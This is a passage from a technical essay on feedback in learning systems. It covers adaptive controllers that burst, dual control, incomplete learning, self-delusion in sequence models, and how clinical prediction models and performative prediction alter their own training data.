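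With d = 1.0 and θ₀ = 1.5, the value Åström uses, the resting estimate is 2.5. A deviation of 0.01 in the output alternates between one side of the target and the other, grows by less than 5 per cent a step, and reaches 0.2 after about 65 steps. About 20 steps later, the output is swinging between roughly −0.2 and 2.2.

Those swings provide the variation that learning had lacked. An estimate of 2.5 predicts correctly only when the output is 1. When the output is 2.2, the push makes up a smaller part of the total, and the correct estimate would be about 1.95. The prediction errors are now large, and the estimate drops from 2.7 to below 2.3 within five steps. The loop is stable again at that value, so the swings shrink. As they do, the estimate climbs back towards 2.5, and the next burst comes about 16 steps after the first. Åström explains that the neglected push makes the resting point unstable,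 while the ordinary dynamics pull the system back strongly when it is further away. The output therefore neither settles nor grows without limit.

Noise can cause bursts without any such push, because the update rule carries sensor noise into the loop's coefficients. Åström models this as a system that returns to zero at a rate that jitters randomly. As the jitter increases, the output spends more time very close to zero but also makes more very large excursions. Beyond a certain level, the variance is infinite, although the average still returns to zero. A performance report based on the typical error could therefore show an improvement while the risk of a large excursion was rising.

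### What each remedy costs

The simplest remedy is to switch learning off once the controller works well. Bernhardsson and Åström list a version of this called automatic tuning, in which the controller adjusts itself only on demand. However, switching learning off makes the current error in the estimate permanent. In the bursting model with d = 0.9, a frozen estimate holds the output exactly at a target of 1, but if the target moves to 2, the output settles at about 1.5. A frozen controller also cannot adapt to wear in the process.

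Adding a small test signal addresses the cause but makes control worse. Suppose random disturbances with a standard deviation of 1 act on the process with a = 0.9 and b = 0.5. A random test signal with the same standard deviation raises the variance of the output by 25 per cent and lets the engineer estimate b with a standard error of 0.05 after about 400 steps. A signal a fifth as large raises the variance by only 1 per cent but needs about 10,000 steps to reach the same standard error. The added variance, summed over all the steps, is the same in both cases, so the engineer can only choose how to spread it over time.

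Stronger test signals may be even less worthwhile when the task is to stabilise an unknown process. In the numerical experiments of *On Stochastic Continuous-Time Linear System Identification for Adaptive Stabilization* (2026), the probability of failure fell exponentially with total observation time. Strengthening the test signal helped much less, and its benefit levelled off. This is a problem because the engineer may not have long to observe an unstable process.

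The remaining remedies change the update rule. *Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms* (Tsakalis, 1997) compares several of them on a process whose output changes at a rate equal to its input. The controller had one gain on the command and one on the output, with correct values of 1 and −1. In each cycle, the command was tiny for 85 time units, while a small disturbance equal to −5 times the output was added. This disturbance acted like extra feedback of −5, so the update rule moved the controller's feedback gain towards 4, which gives the correct total of −1. Then the disturbance vanished and the command rose to 1. The feedback gain, now near 4, reinforced every movement of the output, which rose sharply until the update rule corrected the gain.

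Fixed bounds on the parameters, which engineers call projection, did not prevent this. Tsakalis let the feedback gain range from −4 to 4, and a large burst occurred in every cycle. Tsakalis also proves that, for a wide class of estimators, an arbitrarily small disturbance can cause bursts when excitation is poor. However small the disturbance, the worst burst depends on the size of the signals and of the permitted parameter range, so bounds help only if they are tight.

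A dead zone reduced the bursts considerably, but the output was sometimes off by almost 2 when the command was only 1. A dead zone also fails if the process itself changes during a quiet period. The change produces no error while the signals are small, so the estimator does not adjust, and the error appears when the signals grow again. The learning thermostat has the same weakness in mild weather.

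Tsakalis's best result came from parameter bounds that tightened during operation. A second estimator used a known limit on the disturbance to rule out parameter values inconsistent with the measurements. The first burst was as bad as with fixed bounds, but it supplied the data needed to exclude the dangerous region, and later bursts were small. The error also went to zero whenever the disturbance was absent. The method needs more computation and a reliable limit on every disturbance, including the effects of starting up. If that limit is wrong, the method can rule out every value and have to start again. If the process changes, the method is vulnerable to bursting, much as a dead zone is.

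Leakage, the constant pull towards preset values that engineers also call σ-modification, is easy to apply because it requires no advance knowledge of how large the parameters or disturbances can be. But it biases the estimates and can itself cause bursts. Suppose an unstable process needs a high gain, and the learning rule raises the gain whenever the output is away from zero. Once the output is near zero, only the leakage acts. It lowers the gain until the gain can no longer stabilize the process, the output grows, and the rule raises the gain again. Some designers therefore apply leakage only to combinations of parameters about which the data contain no information.

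Every one of these remedies requires assumptions, and a drifting process is the hardest case for most of them. A controller that has to follow a changing process needs a source of fresh variation.

### Acting in order to learn

In Feldbaum's dual control, the need for variation is part of choosing each action. Control should be "directing as well as investigating", as Bernhardsson and Åström put it, so the controller compares actions by both their immediate effect and how much their results would improve later actions.

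Caution about uncertain parameters is not enough. Suppose a controller has an estimate b̂ of the strength of its action, with standard deviation σ, and minimises the expected squared output one step ahead. Its action is the certainty-equivalent one multiplied by

b̂² / (b̂² + σ²)

If the estimate b̂ is 0.5 and its uncertainty σ is also 0.5, the controller acts at half the strength it would use if it were certain of b. If σ is 1.5, it acts at a tenth of that strength. Weak actions produce little information about b, so the uncertainty remains and the actions stay weak. *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2015) describes this problem, which has been known since the 1960s as the turn-off phenomenon. A dual controller avoids it by probing. In the paper's two-step example, a small push in either direction has a lower expected cost than doing nothing.

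An exact dual controller is hard to compute because it has to calculate how every possible action would change the whole probability distribution over the parameters, and then how it would act on each new distribution. Bernhardsson and Åström call the idea conceptually very interesting but "unfortunately very complicated".

*Minimax optimal dual control* (Rantzer, 2026) gives an explicit solution for a restricted case, in which the engineer knows how the process behaves by itself, the controller has a single input, and only the effect of that input is unknown, possibly including its direction. If the direction is unknown and the process is unstable, no fixed linear controller is guaranteed to stabilise it. Rantzer's controller acts on its best estimate once it has enough data, and adds a random element when it doesn't. In a simulation with an unstable process, it did nothing for three steps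 because exploring was not yet worthwhile. It then randomised its action for one step, quickly learned the input's effect and went on to control the process. This suggests that probing can be brief. The method has not yet been extended to several inputs, or to a process whose own behaviour is also unknown.

Bartos, Lee and colleagues (2026) note in *Optimistic Online LQR via Intrinsic Rewards* that a controller which always acts on its best estimate can get stuck with estimates that stop improving. Random test signals prevent this, but they keep disturbing the process even in directions where normal operation already supplies data. Their method instead lowers the calculated penalty for movements about which there is little data, so the controller explores those first. Its regret, the total extra penalty compared with a controller designed with full knowledge of the process, grows with the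 square root of time, so running four times as long only doubles it. This is the best possible rate in the worst case. In simulations of an aircraft's pitch and a drone, the method needed less data than the alternatives. It does require an initial model good enough to yield a stabilising controller.

How much data a controller needs also depends on the process. *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* (Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues, 2026) proves a lower limit on the performance gap between the optimal controller and any linear controller learned from a fixed set of records. The limit is high when performance depends strongly on a parameter and the records contain little information about it. It applies to every learning algorithm, so a better algorithm cannot make up for missing variation in the data. Some processes known to be destabilised by small modelling errors require so much data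 that it may be better to redesign the machine or its sensors.

The same shortage affects controllers that learn by imitating an expert. An expert stays close to the right path, so the records contain few examples of recovering from a mistake. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) shows that adding noise to the expert's actions spreads the data in every direction around that path, provided the inputs can move the system in every direction. The paper identifies this with persistent excitation. Adding noise is useful in training, when someone can supervise the noisy runs, but less attractive on a machine already in service.

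### Settling on the wrong answer

A system that acts on its best estimate without probing may settle on a wrong answer and stay there, rather than burst. Keskin and Zeevi (2017) call this incomplete learning in *On Incomplete Learning and Certainty-Equivalence Control*. They show that under certainty equivalence, the estimates have a positive probability of converging to a value at which the chosen action produces no further information, and that this value can be wrong.

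*Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I* (Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto, 2026) gives a stronger result. Its leading example is an advertiser whose sales are a baseline plus a return on each unit of advertising, plus noise. The baseline and the return are both 10, but the advertiser has to learn them. Advertising x units costs x²/2, so the most profitable amount equals the return. The advertiser has the right model, updates its beliefs by the rules of probability and always advertises the amount that currently looks best.

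Suppose the advertiser comes to believe that the return is 8 and the baseline is 26. It advertises 8 units and expects sales of 26 + 8 × 8 = 90. Actual sales average 10 + 10 × 8 = 90, so its forecasts are right on average and it has no reason to revise its estimates. In a simulation, 2,000 such advertisers started with the true values as their best guess. After 5,000 periods, nearly all were close to the curve of beliefs whose forecasts match average sales in this way. Of the 2,000, 56 per cent overestimated their baseline and 44 per cent underestimated it, depending only on the noise they had encountered.

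The advertiser's continual small adjustments fade too quickly to serve as experiments. Information about the return grows with the square of the gap between today's advertising and its past average. A small gap therefore yields little information, so the estimate barely changes and the next gap is also small. Late in the process, each gap is roughly the last one multiplied by a random number that averages 1. Repeated multiplication of this kind usually shrinks the gap. For example, multiplying by 1.5 and then by 0.5 leaves 0.75 of the original. Kaji and colleagues prove that the information from all future adjustments adds up to a finite amount, which is too little to find the true return. For almost all true values, a learner that chooses its actions smoothly from its beliefs and responds to changes in the estimated return ends up wrong with probability one. They apply this result to automated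 bidding and pricing, including by AI agents instructed to maximise each period's result.

Rules that aim the predicted outcome at a fixed target are an exception, and complete learning can be likely with them. Many controllers hold a target, but this result offers them only limited reassurance because the outcome in this model depends only on the current action. In most controlled processes, earlier actions also affect the outcome.

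A wrong belief of this kind can cost a firm little. The advertiser who settles on 8 units earns an average of 58 per period, when it could earn 60. In *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II* (2026), Kaji and colleagues show that even a planner who values information, and experiments whenever doing so is profitable, will generally fail to learn the truth if it gives future profits any less weight than present ones. Eventually, further experiments cost more than they are worth. Incomplete learning can therefore be the right choice for the current decision, but it is risky to use the resulting estimate for a different one. If the cost of advertising halved, the same firm would advertise 16 units when 20 would be best, and would forecast sales of 154 when the true average was 170, though it could learn from those errors. Kaji and colleagues add that their conclusion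 could change if the learner had outside data or were required to experiment.

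## Updating a causal model from actions the system chose itself

The advertiser that settled on the wrong return reasoned correctly. It treated only the sales that followed as evidence about the market, not its own decision to buy 8 units of advertising. A system that learned its behaviour by imitating experts can easily make the mistake of treating its own actions as evidence, because an expert's actions are evidence about the world.

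### The two update formulas

Suppose a delivery robot crosses a large building many times a day by a left or a right corridor. Each day, one corridor is the better route. Either is equally likely to be better, and the robot doesn't know which is. The porters know, and they go left with probability 0.9 if left is better and 0.1 if right is better. Anyone who sees a porter go left should therefore raise the probability that left is better from 0.5 to 0.9.

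The robot, trained on records of the porters, goes left by chance. If it updates as though a porter had made the choice, its probability that left is the better route also rises to 0.9, and after it goes left a second time, to 0.988. But it has learned nothing about which route is better, because nobody who knew influenced either choice.

Write θ for the hidden state of the world (here, which corridor is better), a for the action and o for the outcome. If someone who knew θ chose the action, the correct update is

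P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)

where ∝ means "proportional to". If the system chose the action without knowing θ, the correct update is

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a)

The notation do(a) marks the action as an intervention. The second formula leaves out P(a | θ), the likelihood of the action, because it is the same for every hypothesis and cancels out. The robot chose using only what it already knew, so which corridor was actually better did not affect the probability of its choice.

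The outcome, however, is evidence about which corridor is better. Suppose deliveries arrive on time three times in four through the better corridor and one time in four through the other. The table shows a robot that keeps going left and arriving late.

| Late trips by the left corridor | Probability that left is better, counting the robot's own turns as evidence | Probability counting only the outcomes |
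|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.04 |

The robot divides its odds on the left corridor by three after each late arrival, but wrongly multiplies them by nine for each left turn. Its odds on the left corridor therefore triple each time it turns left and arrives late.

The correct rule also works when the causal model itself is uncertain. Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026), in *Unintended Consequences*, multiply the probability of each candidate model by the chance that it would produce the observed outcome once the system's action is imposed on it. For example, the heating controller's records could not show whether open blinds or sunshine warmed the house. Suppose the house warmed quickly on 80 per cent of the mornings when the occupants had opened the blinds, 40 per cent of all mornings are sunny, and the controller now opens the blinds on mornings it picks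 at random. On those mornings, the blinds model predicts quick warming 80 per cent of the time and the sun model 40 per cent. If the two models start out equally likely, one morning of slow warming lowers the probability of the blinds model to 0.25, and a second lowers it to 0.1.

Like the advertiser, a system that updates correctly can still keep a wrong model. Halpern and colleagues imagine a tribe that believes its dawn ritual makes the sun rise and has never missed the ritual, so it has never seen the sun rise without it. They contrast this with a colonial governor in India who paid a bounty for dead cobras, until people began to breed them and the number of cobras rose. The governor's model had ruled out that outcome, and updating by multiplication cannot raise a hypothesis's probability from zero. Halpern and colleagues therefore give their agent fallback beliefs for observations that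 its current beliefs cannot explain. Even so, they show that an agent may never reach correct beliefs or stable behaviour.

### Self-delusion in sequence models

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call the robot's error self-delusion and show how it arises in sequence models, which predict the next item in a series and include language models. In their smallest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. The model learns from records of an expert who always knows where the prize is, so every record ends with a prize. When the model has to choose for itself, it picks a box at random and then predicts a prize with certainty, although the correct probability is one half. They write that "one cannot learn from one's own actions, but only from their effects".

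In a longer example with five options, the expert picked the best one 60 per cent of the time. The best option paid out with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. In three runs of 20 rounds, the model treated its past actions as evidence, and in two of them it settled on a wrong option. In another three runs, it treated its actions as interventions, tried more options early on and chose mostly the best one by the end. Six runs are only an illustration, but the formulas predict the same pattern.

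In a conversation, a language model's own words are its actions, and the user's words are its observations. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food assistant that guesses that cheeseburgers are on the menu, accepts the customer's correction that the restaurant serves tacos, and then returns to cheeseburgers. The assistant treats its own guess as if it came from someone who had read the menu. If a developer later trains on a lot of such text, the training only reinforces the guess. Ortega and colleagues expect little harm when the observations reveal most of the hidden state, as they would if the customer pasted the menu into the conversation.

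Ordinary adaptive controllers avoid self-delusion by default. Their identifiers predict the output that follows an action but not the action itself, so no action likelihood can enter the update by mistake.

For models that do predict actions, Ortega and colleagues propose a remedy called counterfactual teaching. During training, the model predicts what the expert would do and takes an action drawn at random from that prediction. The expert then reveals what they would have done in the same situation. The training penalises the model for giving the expert's action a low probability, but applies no penalty to the action the model took. The model learns to predict outcomes in the ordinary way. With enough training, its predictions approach those of the formula without the action likelihood.

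Counterfactual teaching requires an expert who knows the hidden state and can respond in any situation the model's actions lead to. Recorded demonstrations can't replace the expert. Once the model's action differs from the recorded one, the recording no longer shows what would happen next. Switching to another recording that starts with the model's action doesn't solve this, because that recording might come from a day when the other corridor was better. In 2021, Ortega and colleagues described learning from recordings alone as an open problem.

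The remedy also depends on the model having the right causal structure. If someone put the prize in the chosen box after the choice, the choice would show where the prize was, and the model should count it as evidence.

### Later tests and an objection

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) tested the two formulas in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*. In each episode, the learners chose repeatedly among five options, one of them correct, and received noisy feedback after every choice. The learners differed only in whether their formula included the likelihood of their own actions. After 2,000 steps, averaged over 100 trials, the learner without that term made no more mistakes than the expert wherever the feedback carried any information. For some error rates, the other learner repeated its first random choice indefinitely and was right in only one episode in five.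 Engineers had already seen self-driving systems repeat their last steering or braking action in this way, a failure they call latching.

A small change in either error rate could switch the learner from success to failure. Suppose the delivery robot is almost certain that left is better when right is. On each trip, the outcome gives it some true evidence against left, and its own turn gives it some false evidence for left. On average, the two balance exactly when the porters are as reliable as the outcomes. If the porters are right 90 per cent of the time and the outcomes 75 per cent, the false evidence outweighs the true evidence and the robot can stay wrong forever. If the porters were right only 60 per cent of the time, the robot would recover. Swamy and colleagues likewise found that a less reliable expert made latching less common.

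They also prove that the learner can sometimes match the expert's long-run performance by practising in the environment, without asking the expert questions. For this to work, the hidden state has to become identifiable over time, and the learner has to be able to recover from early mistakes. Practising gives the learner on-policy data, meaning records produced by the same version of the model that is now being updated.

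Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, tried such retraining on a small neural network. The network had to open a padlock with 15 switches. Ten had the same correct setting in every game, and the last five varied. The experts in its training data always knew the whole code, so every switch they flipped was correct, and the network learned to predict success after its own guesses too. Douglas and colleagues then let it play, labelled its unsuccessful games as failures, and trained it on them. The statistical distance between its predicted and actual chance of success fell from 1.3863 to 0.1773. Its accuracy rose only from 16.3 to 17.1 per cent, because it still had no access to the last five settings.

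This result is compatible with the warning about training on generated text, because the padlock games included the outcome of each attempt. A web page full of a model's wrong guesses may contain no sign that they were wrong.

Retraining can also correct a model's expectations of its own future actions. In a card game described by Douglas and colleagues, a player who chooses diamonds three times always wins, and a player who starts with hearts wins half the time, whatever they choose next. When players choose at random, only a third of the winners start with diamonds, because most players who start that way later choose another suit and lose. A model that imitates the winners therefore starts with diamonds only a third of the time, even though it would then keep choosing diamonds and win. If it repeatedly retrains on its own winning games, the share of games it starts with diamonds rises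 to 1/2, 2/3 and 4/5, and approaches 1.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports a related weakness in full-scale language models, which make more errors when the context contains their own earlier errors. Telling the model to check its work did not fully solve the problem. Keeping only the most recent turns in the context helped, but this works only for tasks that don't depend on older material. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that the effect does not depend on a model's size but disappears when the model reasons before answering. Self-delusion is one possible explanation, since an error in a document is normally good evidence that its author will make more. These experiments concern errors in the context, so they do not show what would happen if a developer trained a model on the same conversations.

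*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) challenges the idea that an agent should always treat its own action as separate from the rest of the world. It develops a theory of agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. If a thousand copies of a navigation program choose a route at the same moment, one copy's choice of the bridge is good evidence that the bridge will be crowded. Leaving the action out of the update would discard that information. The objection matters when other agents reason similarly, but it doesn't apply to the delivery robot, whose random turn is unrelated to the state of the corridor.

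### Records that leave out the reason for an action

A system can treat its own new actions correctly and still draw wrong conclusions about cause and effect from old records. This happens when whoever chose the recorded actions used information that also affected the outcome but is missing from the record. Statisticians call the missing information a confounder.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, half are severely ill. Doctors can see which ones, but the record doesn't include severity. They treat 80 per cent of the severe cases and 20 per cent of the mild ones. Treatment lowers the death rate from 40 to 30 per cent in severe cases and from 10 to 5 per cent in mild ones. But in the record, 25 per cent of the treated patients die, compared with 16 per cent of the untreated ones. A system that learned from this record would estimate that the treatment is harmful, although it helps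 both groups. Data from a million more patients treated the same way would make this wrong estimate more precise without correcting it.

The mistake can also make an action look better than it is. Douglas and colleagues describe a stock trader who can tell whether a price is about to rise or fall and buys or sells accordingly, so both actions are always followed by a profit. A model trained on these trades without the trader's private knowledge will predict a profit from either action, but its own trades will lose money half the time.

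This problem is less likely in records of a system's own actions, but it can still occur. A later version of the system may no longer receive an input that an earlier version used, or a person may have overridden some decisions for reasons nobody wrote down.

### Outcomes that a successful action has changed

Even when the record includes everything that influenced an action, a successful action can make the record misleading for prediction. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a model that warns when a patient with sepsis is likely to develop dangerously low blood pressure. Clinicians respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, the patient's blood pressure stays stable, and the warning looks like a false alarm.

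If the developer retrains on such records, the model's estimate of risk can swing back and forth. Suppose 40 in 100 patients with a certain sign die without treatment and 20 die with it, and the model raises an alert when the risk is above 30 per cent. The first version estimates the risk at 40 per cent and raises alerts. The alerts lead to treatment and deaths fall to 20, so a version retrained on the latest year estimates the risk at 20 per cent and raises no alerts. Without treatment, deaths return to 40 and the next version raises alerts again, even though each version fits its data perfectly.

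In *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models*, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023) used data from 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston to estimate the damage caused when clinicians act on a model's predictions. The models predicted death or acute kidney injury within five days of admission (ACP Internist, *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time*, 2023). The simulations varied how often clinicians acted on the predictions and how well their treatments worked. When a simulated treatment succeeded, it changed the outcome available for later training.

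Vaid and colleagues set each mortality model to detect 90 per cent of deaths and measured its specificity, the share of survivors for whom it correctly raised no alert. After a single retraining, specificity fell by 9 to 39 per cent. A mortality model created after a kidney-injury model was already in use lost 8 to 15 per cent of its specificity, because treatments prompted by the older model had changed who died. When both models were in use at once, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1 to 28 per cent. No updating method they tested worked in every setting. The ranges are wide because they depend on what the study assumed about clinicians' behaviour, which a hospital rarely knows in advance.

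Later evidence from a deployed system suggests a smaller effect. CHARTwatch, in use at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto since October 2020, predicts which patients on medical wards will deteriorate. Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025), in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, followed 100 consecutive alerts and used their observations to simulate retraining. In the simulated setting closest to the hospital's experience, an alert had about a 10 per cent chance of saving the patient. Each retraining changed the model's AUC, the chance that it ranks a patient who deteriorates above one who doesn't, by less than 2 per cent. The losses added up over successive retrainings, so a hospital that retrains often could see a larger drop. The result cannot be compared directly with Vaid and colleagues' figures, because AUC and specificity measure different things.

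Colacci and colleagues reduced the problem by excluding patients who had an alert but did not deteriorate from the retraining data. This removes patients whom the alert may have saved, but it also removes genuine false alarms, which the next version needs to learn to stop raising them.

The problem can also arise on a national scale. Scotland's SPARRA score estimates nearly every resident's risk of an emergency admission in the next 12 months, and family doctors can use it to decide who needs extra care. In *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, Liley, Bohner and colleagues (2024) trained the fourth version on records from 4.8 million people, made while the third version was in use. If the third version had prompted doctors to help people with a particular risk factor, that factor would look less dangerous in the new data. Replacing the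 old score could then draw care away from the people the old score had protected. Liley and colleagues explain this risk but do not measure how much the old score had changed admissions.

### Judging a model whose advice works

The same effect can mislead a developer who only wants to know whether a model is still accurate. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) reports simulations in which the model itself never got worse. But when it raised the probability of treatment by 16 percentage points, its measured sensitivity was off by about 40 per cent, and the measured share of correct alerts by about 65 per cent. A hospital that trusted those measurements might retrain or abandon a model that looked less accurate because it was saving lives.

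Ansari and colleagues correct the measurements with an estimate of how much the model has changed the outcome. Suppose alerts go to 10 per cent of patients, 20 per cent of those patients die, and the alerts have lowered the death rate across all patients by 1 percentage point. All the prevented deaths were among patients with alerts, so without the model the death rate in that group would have been 20 + 1/0.1 = 30 per cent. The calculation needs an accurate estimate of the treatment's effect. This requires that there are no unrecorded confounders, which nobody can verify from the data. The method also applies only to yes-or-no outcomes with one prediction per patient, and only if the model influences clinicians through its alerts alone.

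Stable accuracy can also be a bad sign. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* examines models that stay accurate after deployment while making patients worse off. If a model predicts that a patient will not survive an operation, the surgeon may decide not to operate, and the patient's death then confirms the prediction. A fall in the model's ability to distinguish between patients with different outcomes may even mean that deploying it helped patients.

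### Recording probabilities and reweighting

A system can make its future records much more useful by storing the probability with which it chose each action. Suppose a system had decided whether to treat each of the 1,000 hypothetical patients, using the same probabilities as the doctors, and had recorded those probabilities. An analyst could then count each patient as 1 divided by the probability of the action that patient received. Among treated patients, the 120 deaths in severe cases count as 120/0.8 = 150, and the 5 deaths in mild cases count as 5/0.2 = 25. This gives an estimate of 175 deaths if all 1,000 patients had been treated. The same calculation for untreated patients gives 250 deaths if none had been treated. The analysis correctly shows that the treatment helps, even though the record doesn't include severity, because the stored probabilities provide the information needed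 to correct for it.

A successful treatment hides the risk patients would face without it. Reweighting can also recover that risk, provided some high-risk patients go untreated. If the system treats them all, there are no untreated patients to reweight. If it treats 99 per cent, each untreated patient counts as 100, and one unexpected death can greatly change the estimate. Reliable reweighting therefore requires the system to choose the apparently worse action fairly often, which does little harm when recommending films but may be unacceptable when treating patients.

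The recorded probability must also match how likely each patient actually was to be treated. If clinicians can ignore the system, an analyst has to estimate that likelihood, which again requires assuming that the record includes everything that influenced the clinicians' decisions.

### Small random changes

A less disruptive method adds a little random noise to the system's predictions and leaves its choices almost unchanged. Wager, Chamandy and colleagues designed it in *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (2014) for systems whose engineers can't list every way a prediction might influence later ones. Their example is a search engine that classifies pages as news partly by how often people click on them. If it features the pages it classifies as news, people click on them more, and the pages then look even more like news.

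Today's predictions and tomorrow's are usually similar even without feedback, so their similarity doesn't prove that one affects the other. But the noise in today's predictions is random and unrelated to anything else, so if tomorrow's predictions vary with it, feedback must be the reason. In the simplest case, raising today's prediction by 1 raises tomorrow's by β, which the engineer estimates by regressing tomorrow's predictions on today's noise. If the feedback continues, a β of 0.5 eventually doubles a prediction that would otherwise stay constant, and a β of 1 or more makes it grow without limit.

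The standard error of β is roughly the natural variation in the predictions divided by the size of the noise and by the square root of the number of predictions. With noise a tenth as large as the natural variation, 10,000 predictions give a standard error of 0.1. If the noise is halved, the same standard error requires four times as many predictions. Fewer are needed if the analysis accounts for the part of tomorrow's prediction that today's already explains.

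The pilot study used a classifier from a working search engine and about 100,000 historical records. Wager and colleagues added artificial feedback to the records, following about half a dozen rules, and simulated five periods with a small amount of noise in each. Their method recovered the general shape of the feedback, including a sudden jump, even though the rules broke its assumption that feedback simply adds to the next prediction. This shows that the method can detect feedback of a realistic size, but the study did not measure how much feedback the live search engine had.

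Like the probing in dual control, the noise makes performance somewhat worse now in exchange for information. A search engine's results would be in a slightly worse order. In a hospital, noise in a risk score would change a patient's care only if it moved the score across the alert threshold. The risk would therefore fall on borderline patients, for whom clinicians are least sure that treatment helps, and the hospital would learn little about the patients at highest risk. The method also shows only that predictions influence later predictions. Finding out whether that influence does harm takes a separate investigation.

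### Holding cases out

The most direct remedy is to withhold the model's output, or the action it would prompt, for a random group of cases. The outcomes in this group show what happens without the model, so they can be used to test the current version and train the next. In *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention*, Chen, Sjoding and Wiens point out that evaluating a model on only the untreated group is unbiased but wastes the data from the other cases.

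In the hypothetical example, treatment lowers the overall death rate from 25 to 17.5 per cent. Leaving 500 patients untreated would measure the untreated rate with a standard error of about 2 percentage points, but it would also cause about 38 extra deaths. Withholding only the model's output is less drastic, because clinicians can still treat anyone they judge to be at risk. However, Ansari and colleagues warn that withholding the output becomes hard to justify once clinicians rely on the model and it is part of standard care. A hold-out group is easiest to defend when the model is new and nobody knows whether it helps.

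Every update raises the problem again, because a trial of one version doesn't directly test the next. *Just Trial Once* (Chen and Oberst, 2025) gives conditions under which data from one past randomised trial can be used to estimate the effect of an updated model, or at least to bound that effect. When those conditions hold, the hospital can avoid repeating the trial.

Liley and colleagues suggest a precaution for SPARRA that requires no random action. Doctors would see the higher of the old and new scores, so a person who had been protected because of a high old score would not suddenly appear safe. The combined score is slightly less accurate than the new one alone. If developers kept the higher score with every new version, the scores would also tend to rise gradually, because the highest of several imperfect estimates is usually too high.

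## When the system changes the data it will be trained on

Each new version of Scotland's SPARRA score learns from records made while an earlier version was in use. Repeated retraining of this kind produces a series of models, each of which affects the data used to train the next. Whether the series converges depends largely on how strongly each model affects the data.

### When repeated retraining settles

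Suppose a video site predicts how many minutes visitors will spend on a video, and displays the video more prominently when the prediction is high. If the site predicts θ minutes, visitors watch for 10 + εθ minutes on average. The video itself accounts for the 10 minutes, and each predicted minute adds ε minutes. Each time the site retrains, it predicts the average it has just recorded.

If ε is 0.5 and the first prediction is 0, the predictions run 0, 10, 15, 17.5 and settle at 20 minutes, where visitors watch for as long as the site predicts. If ε is 1.2, the predictions run 0, 10, 22, 36.4 and keep growing, even though each one exactly matches its training data.

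Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, worked out a general condition for retraining to settle. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. Their condition uses three numbers:

- The sensitivity ε limits how much the data respond to the model. If the parameters of two models are a distance d apart, the data that follow from deploying them differ by at most εd. The difference between two sets of data is the average distance that data points would have to move to turn one set into the other.
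- The smoothness β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change when the data or the parameters change. The loss is the penalty for errors that training minimises.
- The strong convexity γ is a minimum on how sharply the loss curves upwards, so a large γ means a well-defined lowest point.

If ε is less than γ/β, retraining converges to a single stable point from any starting model. If the video site minimises half the squared error, β and γ are both 1, so retraining converges if ε is less than 1.

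To see why, suppose we deploy two models a distance d apart and retrain each on the data that follow. The two sets of data differ by at most εd, so the slopes of the two average losses differ by at most βεd at any point. Where one loss is lowest, its slope is zero, so the other loss has a slope of at most βεd. Because that other loss curves by at least γ, its lowest point is at most βεd/γ away. Retraining therefore multiplies the distance between the models by at most εβ/γ. If this factor is below 1, the distance shrinks every round and all starting models converge to the same point.

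In the video example with ε = 0.5, the distance from 20 halves each round. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) notes that convergence slows as the feedback approaches the limit. With ε = 0.95, the site would need about 45 rounds to remove nine-tenths of the initial error, compared with four at ε = 0.5.

Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail to converge if any one of the assumptions is missing. In one of their examples, the outcome is 1 if the prediction is below a half and 0 otherwise, so the retrained model's predictions alternate between 1 and 0 forever. The hospital model whose alerts switched on and off with each retraining had the same problem, because treatment changed abruptly at the alert threshold. The theory also assumes that the data depend only on the model now in use. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey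 of the field, *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, that people in the basic version respond to each model as if it were the first.

Retraining can also settle when the condition is not met. Perdomo and colleagues simulated a bank that scored 18,357 loan records while applicants adjusted three of their ten recorded features, such as the number of open credit lines, to look safer. Retraining settled within a few rounds when applicants responded weakly, but not when they responded strongly. In a variant that took one small training step per round, every response strength they tried was above the limit for guaranteed convergence, but training still converged at the weaker ones.

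### A stable model may not have the lowest error

A model is stable if retraining on the data it produces returns the same model, but another model might make smaller errors on the data it would produce. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends on the prediction. Suppose the coin comes up heads with probability 0.6 + 0.25θ when the model predicts 0.5 + θ. The stable prediction is 0.633, which equals the resulting probability of heads, and its average squared error is 0.2322. If the model predicts 0.7 instead, the true probability is only 0.65, but the average squared error falls to 0.2300.

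The wrong prediction scores better because it makes the coin more lopsided, and a lopsided coin is easier to predict. In general, if the probability is 0.5 + μ + εθ, the stable value of θ is μ/(1 − ε) and the value with the lowest error is μ/(1 − 2ε). Minimising error can therefore reward a model for making people more predictable. If a bank predicts that a borrower will default and therefore charges a higher interest rate, the higher rate may cause the default, which would improve the bank's prediction score.

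Stable models are also easier to find. A developer can check that a model is stable by retraining it once, but finding the model with the lowest error usually requires learning how the data would respond to every possible model, as Kehrenberg and colleagues explain. Perdomo and colleagues prove that when the loss is strongly convex and does not change too fast with the data, the two kinds of model are within a distance proportional to ε/γ of each other. When feedback is weak, it therefore matters little which one the developer aims for.

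### When the model's influence is strong

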